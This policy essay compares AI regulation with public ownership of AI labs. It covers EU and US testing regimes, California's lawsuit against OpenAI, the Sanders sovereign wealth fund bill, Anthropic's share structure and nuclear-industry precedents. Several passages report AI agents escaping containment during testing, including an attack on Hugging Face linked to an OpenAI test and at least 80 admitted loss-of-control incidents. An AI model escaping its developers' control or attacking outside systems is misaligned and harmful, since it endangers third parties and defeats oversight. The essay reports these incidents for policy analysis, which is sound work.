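The act is weakest during testing. The Commission has questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their agents got out of control, but some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the rules would cover a model in testing only after containment failed, and a company may well challenge even that in court. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, so the dispute over when the act begins to apply matters a good deal.

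The Commission's record suggests that it will use its powers. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services.

### Government testing before release

The main civilian tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with CAISI.

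A developer has to do only what it has agreed to do. Officials learn what the tests find, and the developer can fix a problem before anyone outside has the model. But CAISI can't make the developer fix it, and a developer that dislikes the arrangement can leave. Tests can also miss problems, as they did with Fable.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have given the center a legal basis and $300 million over three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would have checked the largest labs every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a single year-long violation could have led to $365 million in penalties. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three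 years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a three-year freeze in the later bill.

### Suing after the harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July hack. The state's AI law had not required a report of the incident, so Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older, more general laws. He accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public. He wants a judge to make the company change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major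 lab has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

California's suit against OpenAI is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

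Liability gives a company a financial reason to take into account the damage it might cause, without prescribing precautions in advance. The private owner in the earlier model of safety testing had no such reason. The incentive weakens if the company doubts that it will lose in court, and it fails for a catastrophe that would cause many times more damage than the company could pay for.

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over information, though not easily. In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A public owner could have demanded the files the same day. But some of what Bonta wants to know may not have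 been in them, because Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

The suit would probably survive the federal bill, because the FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable laws in place. In March, the White House also said Congress should let states keep enforcing general consumer-protection law against AI developers.

### Did firms comply, and did harm fall?

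The companies have changed some of what they publish. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the laws of all three states on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. In September, OpenAI published a policy for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, though the July hack and the investigations that followed may explain that better than any statute. SB 53 may also deserve less credit than it seems to because, according to its preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

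Evidence of compliance is patchy. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Commission's list of more than 30 companies without training-data summaries is one of the few firm counts, and it suggests considerable non-compliance with a fairly simple duty.

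The clearest changes to releases came from an export-control order, which led to the withdrawal of Fable, and a White House request, which led to the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. A developer can comply with SB 53 without delaying a model's release, since it may publish its report the same day.

None of this shows that the rules have reduced the harm AI systems do. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but there is no earlier count to compare this with. Companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. A rise in known incidents next year could mean either that more are happening or that companies are hiding fewer.

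California will start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027. Under the current definition of an incident, a summary could show none in a year when agents had escaped repeatedly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 largely as a way to produce evidence, because governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. That aim is sensible but depends on counting near misses. For now, the cut from 10 percent to 7 is an assumption.

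### When a partial rule does net harm

Even if a rule does prevent incidents, it might make something worse more likely later on. Count the harm from one serious incident as 1. Lowering the five-year chance of an incident from 41 to 30 percent then saves about 0.105. If a later catastrophe would be H times as bad as an incident, and the rule raises the chance of that catastrophe by q, the rule does net harm when

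q × H > 0.105.

If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad, the rule does net harm only if it raises the chance by more than about 0.1 percentage points. (Allowing for the possibility of several incidents raises the saving to 0.15, which makes little difference.)

That threshold is low. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent without the rule, an increase to 5.1 percent would roughly cancel the rule's benefit. For a catastrophe 10,000 times as bad, an increase of 0.001 percentage points would be enough. Critics of partial rules therefore need to show only that a very small side effect is real.

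But the same rule may also make the catastrophe less likely. An outside tester who catches flaws that would have caused small accidents may also catch one that would have caused a huge accident. Suppose testing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4.5 percent. The rule would then do net harm only if its side effects raised that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. When the possible catastrophe is very large, whether the rule does more good than harm depends almost entirely on its net effect on the chance of catastrophe, and very little on the smaller incidents it prevents.

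### Testing the objections

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required audits and an emergency off switch. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology." He was objecting that the bill covered only the most expensive models, but the worry applies to any partial rule.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Ten months after it took effect, more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Officials may be easier to reassure. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the gaps that the July hack had exposed, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. In this case the law gave officials an excuse for a while, but it did not stop them from acting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California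 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom soon ordered state agencies to draft tougher rules, including an off switch like the one he had vetoed.

Rules can also entrench large firms, since they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The revenue threshold in the state laws is meant to prevent this by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties. The computing threshold protects them less over time, as more models cross it. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball warns that fixed thresholds will eventually cover firms that can't afford to comply. California's technology department must therefore review the definitions every year, though only legislators can change them.

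It is unclear whether entrenchment would make a catastrophe more likely. A few dominant labs would have more influence over politicians than dozens of small ones, but they would also be easier for inspectors to watch. A government that later wanted public ownership would have fewer companies to buy.

These laws are less likely than most to push work abroad, because they apply to developers anywhere whose models people in the state can use. A lab that moved overseas would escape them only by giving up its customers in the state too. Investors have also kept funding AI in California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of all American venture capital. California might have attracted even more without SB 53, but the law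 clearly hasn't driven out the state's AI industry.

A stricter rule, such as a cap on training, would give labs more reason to leave. In the example, cutting the domestic risk from 10 to 7 percent would bring no net benefit if it raised the yearly risk from foreign labs by about 3 percentage points.

People who want public ownership also worry that weak rules will reduce political support for it. Suppose ownership would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 3 percent. A rule that made ownership less likely by some amount would then raise the chance of catastrophe by a fiftieth of that amount. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as an incident, the rule would do net harm if it lowered the chance of ownership by more than about 5 percentage points. That could easily happen if voters concluded that the problem was solved. But this calculation assumes that ownership makes AI safer. If public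 labs would be no safer than private ones, making ownership less likely would not reduce safety.

The history of the state laws partly supports this worry. New York dropped its audits and release ban to match California's weaker law. Illinois, however, built on the same law and added audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. But Newsom had vetoed that bill, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law.

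All of these examples concern competition between weaker and stronger regulation, so they offer less evidence about ownership. But partial rules did not prevent Sanders from proposing public shares in June 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five months and Illinois legislators had just passed their own bill.

### What a later owner would inherit

The best reply to both the reassurance and the political-will objections is that regulation builds capacities a public owner would need anyway. A government that took over a lab would need people who could test its models, records of past failures, and legal authority to stop dangerous work. The US government has few testers of its own, and it can't quickly train more testers on models it has never seen.

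Some of this is already under way. California requires companies that redact text to keep the unredacted version for five years. New York will have a register of large developers and some of their owners, which would help anyone planning to buy them out. The EU is building its own test environments, and Illinois will create regular work for independent auditors. If California adopts Newsom's proposals, developers of large systems will have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, an ability that a nationalised lab would need as much as a private one.

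These assets are useful only if they contain real information. A new owner would learn little from a quarterly summary that a company writes about itself, and auditors who depend on the labs for work may have learned not to examine them too closely. The assets may also come too late. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading labs to agree on limits to their own pace. The legislators did not want the pact to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Public ownership would also take time to set up, and until then the labs would be subject only to whatever rules already existed.

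## How public shares would become public control

Senator Bernie Sanders turned his proposal for public ownership of AI into a U.S. Senate bill on 18 June 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put half of every large AI company into a public fund and set up a commission to vote the fund's shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would use those votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people" and to push for helpful ones. Pushing a decision through usually takes more power than blocking one, and it is unclear whether half the shares would be enough to do that.

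The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Democrats take over both houses in January, but the bill lapses when this Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth only about $0.9 trillion at their spring valuations, so most of the fund would have to be shares in other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers. Nvidia, worth roughly $5 trillion,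 could supply up to $2.5 trillion.

Because the threshold depends on sales, the tax would not apply to a lab that raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing. A company could build a superintelligence for its own use and stay out of the fund until it decided to earn money from the system.

Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The new AI company could not own, lend to or share directors with a business outside AI, and no company with other lines of business could hold its shares. Read literally, that last condition would force Google and Amazon to give up their shares in Anthropic.

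A company could not easily escape the tax by merging into a foreign one. The merged company would still count as American for tax purposes if the original company's shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. The bill exempts companies that do substantial business in their new home country. It also would not stop researchers from resigning and founding a new lab abroad.

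### A tax paid in shares

The company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. To give the public a fraction f of the company, a company with N shares would issue fN/(1 − f) new ones, which equals N when f is one half.

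To keep the public's stake at half, the company would also have to give the fund a matching share for every share it issued later, including shares it gave to staff. Each share awarded to a researcher would therefore dilute the other private shareholders twice. AI companies rely on stock to attract and keep researchers, so the bill would raise the cost of paying the employees who can most easily leave.

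A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its equity instead of half. By the same formula, it would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 old ones. The fund would then hold a majority, so the bill is most certain to give the public full control of companies that break it.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office says the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to that amount, after deducting the fund's costs, and lets Congress decide how to divide it between direct payments and services such as health care and housing.

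The payments would also be harder to fund than their total suggests. The fund may not make payments that require it to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that company dividends would provide the cash. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Anthropic's part of the dividend would be about $48 billion a year at its May valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent. That is a profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter, or $7.4 billion a year at the same rate, which is less than a sixth of Anthropic's part of the dividend. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's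 *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the payout depends on the shares' market value, so a crash would shrink everyone's cheque.

### Who would cast the votes

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the minority party would write none of them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

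The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so a commissioner could cite public safety to justify voting to delay a model for six months of testing, or solvency to justify voting to release it at once.

The fund's representatives on company boards would have unusual freedom to pursue these goals. Directors normally owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if directors breach those duties. Under the bill, nobody could sue the fund's representatives for advancing the five goals, even if doing so hurt the company's finances.

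This gives the public some of the say that the legitimacy version of the precondition claim demands. But voters would only choose the politicians who choose the commissioners. The commissioners would then choose some of the directors, and the directors would supervise the managers. A voter who disliked a model's release would have hardly any more direct influence over it than over a regulator's decision.

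The commissioners would at least have to publish a quarterly record of their votes. They would also have to publish a yearly report on the conduct of any commissioner who sits on a company's board. But another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so if both clauses are read literally, the report would cover nobody.

### What half the votes can do

Shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's charter. They don't vote on whether to start a training run or release a model, so the commission would have to influence those decisions through the board. Sanders has promised the public equal representation on the board.

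If the fund's directors held half the board's seats, they could defeat any proposal that needed the board's approval. They could block a $10 billion data centre, for example, if the managers had to ask the board before building it. But they couldn't stop a training run that the managers had the authority to start on their own, because stopping it would take a majority of the board. They also couldn't dismiss a chief executive whom the other half of the board supported, or order the company to move researchers from products to safety.

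The fund might do better than an even split, though. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, mergers and charter changes generally require a majority of all the votes shareholders hold, but director elections usually go to the candidates with the most votes cast. A fund with half the shares of an ordinary company could therefore elect the whole board, and so control the company, whenever some other shareholders didn't vote. For example, if the fund had 100 of a company's 200 votes and private shareholders cast only 90 of theirs, the fund could win every seat.

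Board seats would also help the commission learn about models a company has not released. Ordinary shareholders see little beyond what a company publishes, but directors can normally ask for internal records. A director from the commission could read an unreleased model's test results, though the bill would not require the commission to publish confidential company information.

The most valuable safety use of a stake in every large lab would be to slow them all down together, so that no lab covered by the tax could gain by refusing to wait. But the bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct, and a simultaneous pause seems to do that. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the fund's directors pursue the same goals.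 If the ban did work, it would remove one of the best safety reasons for owning half of every lab. Sanders could fix this by adding an exception for safety measures.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, so the public can now buy part of the company. A buyer's rights depend on the class of share.

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
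|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9 percent of the total |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of the total, from one share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors, from one share |
| E | Employees | No | Limited matters only |

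The founders therefore control general votes with a single share that earns them nothing, although they also own many Class A shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share. A government that bought every Class A share on the market would own most of the company's value but still lose any general vote in which the founders opposed it.

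The trust is a group of independent trustees who are supposed to keep the company to its public mission. It has less control of the board than the table suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent. The trust also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

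The Sanders bill would get around the special shares by giving the fund matching shares in every class and overriding company charters. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the fund. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1 percent evenly, the fund would have 25.05 percent of the general vote from that class and 24.95 percent from Class A, or exactly half, and the founders would lose their majority. The fund would also hold one of the two Class T shares, so it and the trust might have to agree before either could elect the directors that the trust now elects alone. Anthropic's charter was not written for a second Class T share, and a court might have to decide what happens if the fund and the trust disagree.

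A share gives its owner only the votes and other rights that the company's charter attaches to it. Buying ordinary shares would therefore give the public little control over Anthropic. A law that rewrote the charter could give the public a great deal of control without transferring any of the profits.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

Even full legal control of a company's board can fail to give control of the company. OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

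The company has since become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, as Boston 25 News reports. The commission in Sanders's bill would have more public authority than OpenAI's old board and could not be bought out, but it would face the same threat from the staff. A government could respond with regulatory powers the board lacked, such as export controls or a ban on unlicensed training by whichever company the staff joined.

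### Vetoes without equity and equity without a say

The U.S. government can already veto some decisions at U.S. Steel without owning ordinary equity in the company. It received a golden share when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the firm, and a golden share carries vetoes over named decisions whatever fraction of the firm it represents. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the veto covers plant closures and other important decisions.

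The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel gives it little control over the company. It paid $8.9 billion for just under 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, which made it the largest shareholder. But the stake is passive and came without board seats, as Thubron notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Under the terms Intel announced, the government also agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It negotiated one protection for its main interest, an option to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

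These are two of about 30 such deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Together they show that a government can negotiate for money and for control separately. The U.S. government got its veto at U.S. Steel because it could have refused to approve the merger, and an AI company would need a comparable reason to accept one. A federal contract or a licence to train large models might be enough.

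A golden share in an AI lab could give its holder a veto over training runs above a certain size, the publication of model weights and the sale of the company. It would cost the public little and leave the profits with private investors. But the holder could veto only decisions that had been foreseen and listed, a gap that economists also find in contracts and laws. A broad veto over "any major training run or release" would cover more unforeseen decisions, and would work much like the licensing law considered earlier.

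### The offers of 5 percent

AI companies have offered the public far less than Sanders wants. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by July OpenAI executives had suggested to officials that the leading American AI companies each contribute 5 percent of their equity to a fund like Alaska's. The fund might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other companies would join.

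OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get about $6. The same percentage from Anthropic, at its May valuation, would raise the payment to about $13. Payments could grow with the companies, but they would have to grow roughly eightyfold to reach Sanders's $1,000 from these two alone.

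Ziady's account mentions no board seats or vetoes. Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5 percent holder could not block anything most other shareholders wanted.

President Trump has also talked about public stakes, saying that under some of the ideas "the American public essentially becomes a partner". The stakes he discussed would be voluntary, while Sanders would make them compulsory. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

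Anthropic has set aside 5 percent of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited-liability company within Anthropic, not a public body, and thezvi explains that its shares carry no vote until someone buys them. Anthropic says the fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people, but will not pay for lobbying. Boston 25 News points out that a charitable foundation must distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, while a company of this kind does not have to. The public might receive a lot of money from the fund, but would have no right to any of it and no control over who received it.

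These offers would share income, but they don't support the precondition claim, since a citizen who received $13 a year from AI companies would have no more power over the companies' training runs than before.

### When the regulator owns shares

A state that owns part of an AI company gains a reason to protect it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would profit from the company's growth.

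The conflict would be much larger under Sanders's bill. If a new safety rule made AI companies 10 percent less valuable, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the maximum yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. The companies could then campaign against the rule by telling voters how much it would reduce their payouts.

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes a similar warning from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven thinks that if the government owned part of the AI companies, it could not stay neutral when it buys from them, taxes them, investigates them or prosecutes them. He also rejects the comparison with Alaska and Norway, whose funds grew from resources that their governments already owned or controlled.

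The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Sanders's aims but think public shares would defeat them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that the fund's managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor. They point to Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, these stakes have not made the companies greener, and Norway's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy.

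It is hard to say how much of that dependence comes from owning shares. Norway also taxes oil profits at 78 percent, so its budget would depend on oil even if the state owned no part of the industry. Sanders and Schneier recommend raising the money through taxes on data centres' energy use or on the amount of text that AI models process, but a government that relied on such a tax would also want people to use more AI. The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so public shares would strengthen an existing conflict of interest.

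As one remedy, Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends holding the shares in a fund that has little or no voting power and is separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would also bar governments from exempting a company from competition law, product liability or safety rules in return for a stake. Otherwise, he warns, a company might treat giving up 5 percent of its shares as "political insurance" that costs less than strict regulation.

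Kalash's remedy, a passive fund, would make it harder for officials to run the companies for political ends, but it would not give the public control of them. It would also leave the government with an interest in the share price. A golden share with no right to profits deals with this conflict of interest better, because its holder gains nothing when the company grows. The public could still collect money through taxes, as it does from every other industry.

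Senator Sanders's bill instead keeps the votes and the money together and relies on the commissioners' mandate to protect the public. Commissioners and their families could not own AI shares, and commissioners could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but not the pressure from Congress and voters to keep the annual payment high.

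### Models that the public builds

Sanders and Schneier would rather have governments build their own models than buy shares in private AI companies. They call this an AI public option, by analogy with a public health insurer that competes with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers that run on renewable energy.

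The public has full control of a public model such as Apertus, without a tax on shares or a fight over charters. Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but Sanders and Schneier think it far surpasses them in transparency and respect for copyright. A public model could push private companies to improve on both if customers cared about these qualities.

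A public model such as Apertus would do much less about dangerous capabilities. A private lab could still keep a powerful model for its own researchers without losing customers. To compete at the frontier, a government would have to spend as much as the leading labs, and it would add another competitor to the race. Building public models might still give the state staff who understand the technology, and regulators need such staff too.

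### What half an AI company costs

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax so that the government would not have to pay for the shares. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. If the courts treated the transfer as a taking, the government could owe roughly the shares' value of $7 trillion, about as much as it spends in a year.

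The cost of buying the shares instead has risen quickly. By October, NBC News was reporting that Anthropic might list at more than $2 trillion. Half of the company would then be worth more than $1 trillion, over twice what half was worth in May. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7 percent above their offer price.

A crash would make public ownership affordable. In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if investors abandoned them. The government would turn their research divisions into national laboratories and run their computing operations like public utilities. The conflict over share prices would disappear because there would be no shares left to protect. Pay would fall to civil-service levels, and dissatisfied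 employees could leave.

That last condition could drive staff out of the laboratories if other companies still paid more. The plan also depends on a collapse that seems less likely now than it did in August, since Anthropic has raised about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying share sale. Investors are unlikely to abandon a company that is visibly close to building superintelligence. If they did so because rivals were giving away equally good models, which Schneier and Sanders consider possible, the government would own the failed company but not control its rivals.

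A tax of half a company's shares doesn't become more expensive as valuations rise, but it may become harder to pass, because every new stock market listing adds voters who would lose money when the public received its shares. The Congressional Research Service counts eight technology companies with significant AI business that together make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index in which many Americans invest their pension savings. The tax would reach only these companies' AI operations, but issuing as many new shares as already exist would still reduce those savings.

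## Safety under public and private ownership in other industries

No government owns a leading AI lab, so nobody can compare the safety of public and private labs. Researchers can instead study nuclear energy, electricity and water supply, because American governments have owned some plants in these industries and regulated the private owners of others. Their history can help show whether a state can regulate private firms that do dangerous work, and whether state ownership makes that work safer.

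### From state monopoly to licences

The United States at first kept nuclear energy under government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and allowed no private commercial use. Jennings wants roughly this arrangement for the most advanced AI models.

The civilian monopoly lasted eight years. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the Cold War first led officials to restrict commercial use and then to reverse course. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. Congress passed a new act in 1954 that gave industry access to technical data and let private companies own reactors under licence. The race with a foreign rival persuaded the US government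 to give up its monopoly, although such a race is a common argument for a national AI project.

The government kept its weapons programme and continued to own the nuclear fuel, which it lent to the companies. To attract them, the AEC offered to do research in its national laboratories and to waive its fuel charges for seven years, while the companies paid to build and run the plants. An equivalent for AI might be private labs that rent computing power from state-owned clusters. The state could then cut off a lab's computing power without owning the lab.

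A company needed two approvals from the AEC, one to build a reactor and one to operate it. It first submitted a safety analysis of the proposed reactor, which the AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed. If the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk, it issued a construction permit, even if some safety questions were still open. The company then needed an operating licence before it could load fuel. The AEC judged each application separately because engineers knew too little, and designs varied too much, for universal standards. The chairman of the expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

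A government can therefore start licensing a dangerous technology before anyone knows how to write proper standards for it, which is roughly where AI regulators are today. The weak point was the AEC's judgment, because the 1954 act required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

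Some members of Congress thought the AEC was still too slow. In 1956 two Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead and introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants of its own. The bill narrowly failed. Its supporters wanted public reactors to speed up development, unlike people such as Jennings, who want public AI for the sake of caution.

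That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build an experimental type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The expert panel had reservations, but the AEC granted the construction permit. Walker and Wellock treat the case as an early sign that the AEC's wish to promote the industry could influence its safety decisions. They write that its competing duties damaged its credibility as a regulator over time.

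Congress split the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation of commercial reactors, while research and weapons went to a separate agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Congress responded to weak oversight by making regulation the NRC's only job, and it left the reactors with their owners rather than taking them over.

### When utilities sold their reactors

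In the late 1990s many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and over the next decade utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so the utilities lost little when a reactor stood idle. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

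Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactor sales and accompanying mergers were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. The buyers probably hadn't just picked the most promising reactors. Davis and Wolfram point out that states usually made the decision to sell, and that in all but one state the utilities sold either every reactor or none.

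Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, concludes that safety at the sold reactors was, if anything, better under the new owners, although running reactors for more of the year could have led to more accidents. She used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at those that were not sold, so that a nationwide improvement would not be credited to the new owners. Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, but the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

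Her explanation is that a safety failure can close a plant for a long time. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. A week's shutdown would cost the owner about $20 million, on top of any repairs. Unlike the private owner in the Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model, a reactor's owner bears much of the damage from a safety failure.

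Later work casts doubt on the size of the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After correcting several problems with the data and methods, it found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The sales may not have made reactors safer, but the paper did not find the decline in safety that critics had feared.

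The sales are also weak evidence about public ownership, because most of the sellers were private too. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) describes them as "regulated, investor-owned utilities". The buyers were free of price regulation, but the NRC regulated the plants' safety both before and after the sales. The studies therefore show that private owners with a strong profit motive can run dangerous plants about as safely as price-regulated private owners, provided that both answer to the same safety regulator, but they can't show whether a state owner would have done better.

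Hausman thinks the regulator is essential. Owners fear a shutdown only if somebody can order one, and they would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe because the law limits their liability. She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs because there is little future profit to protect. A failing AI company might skip safety testing for the same reason.

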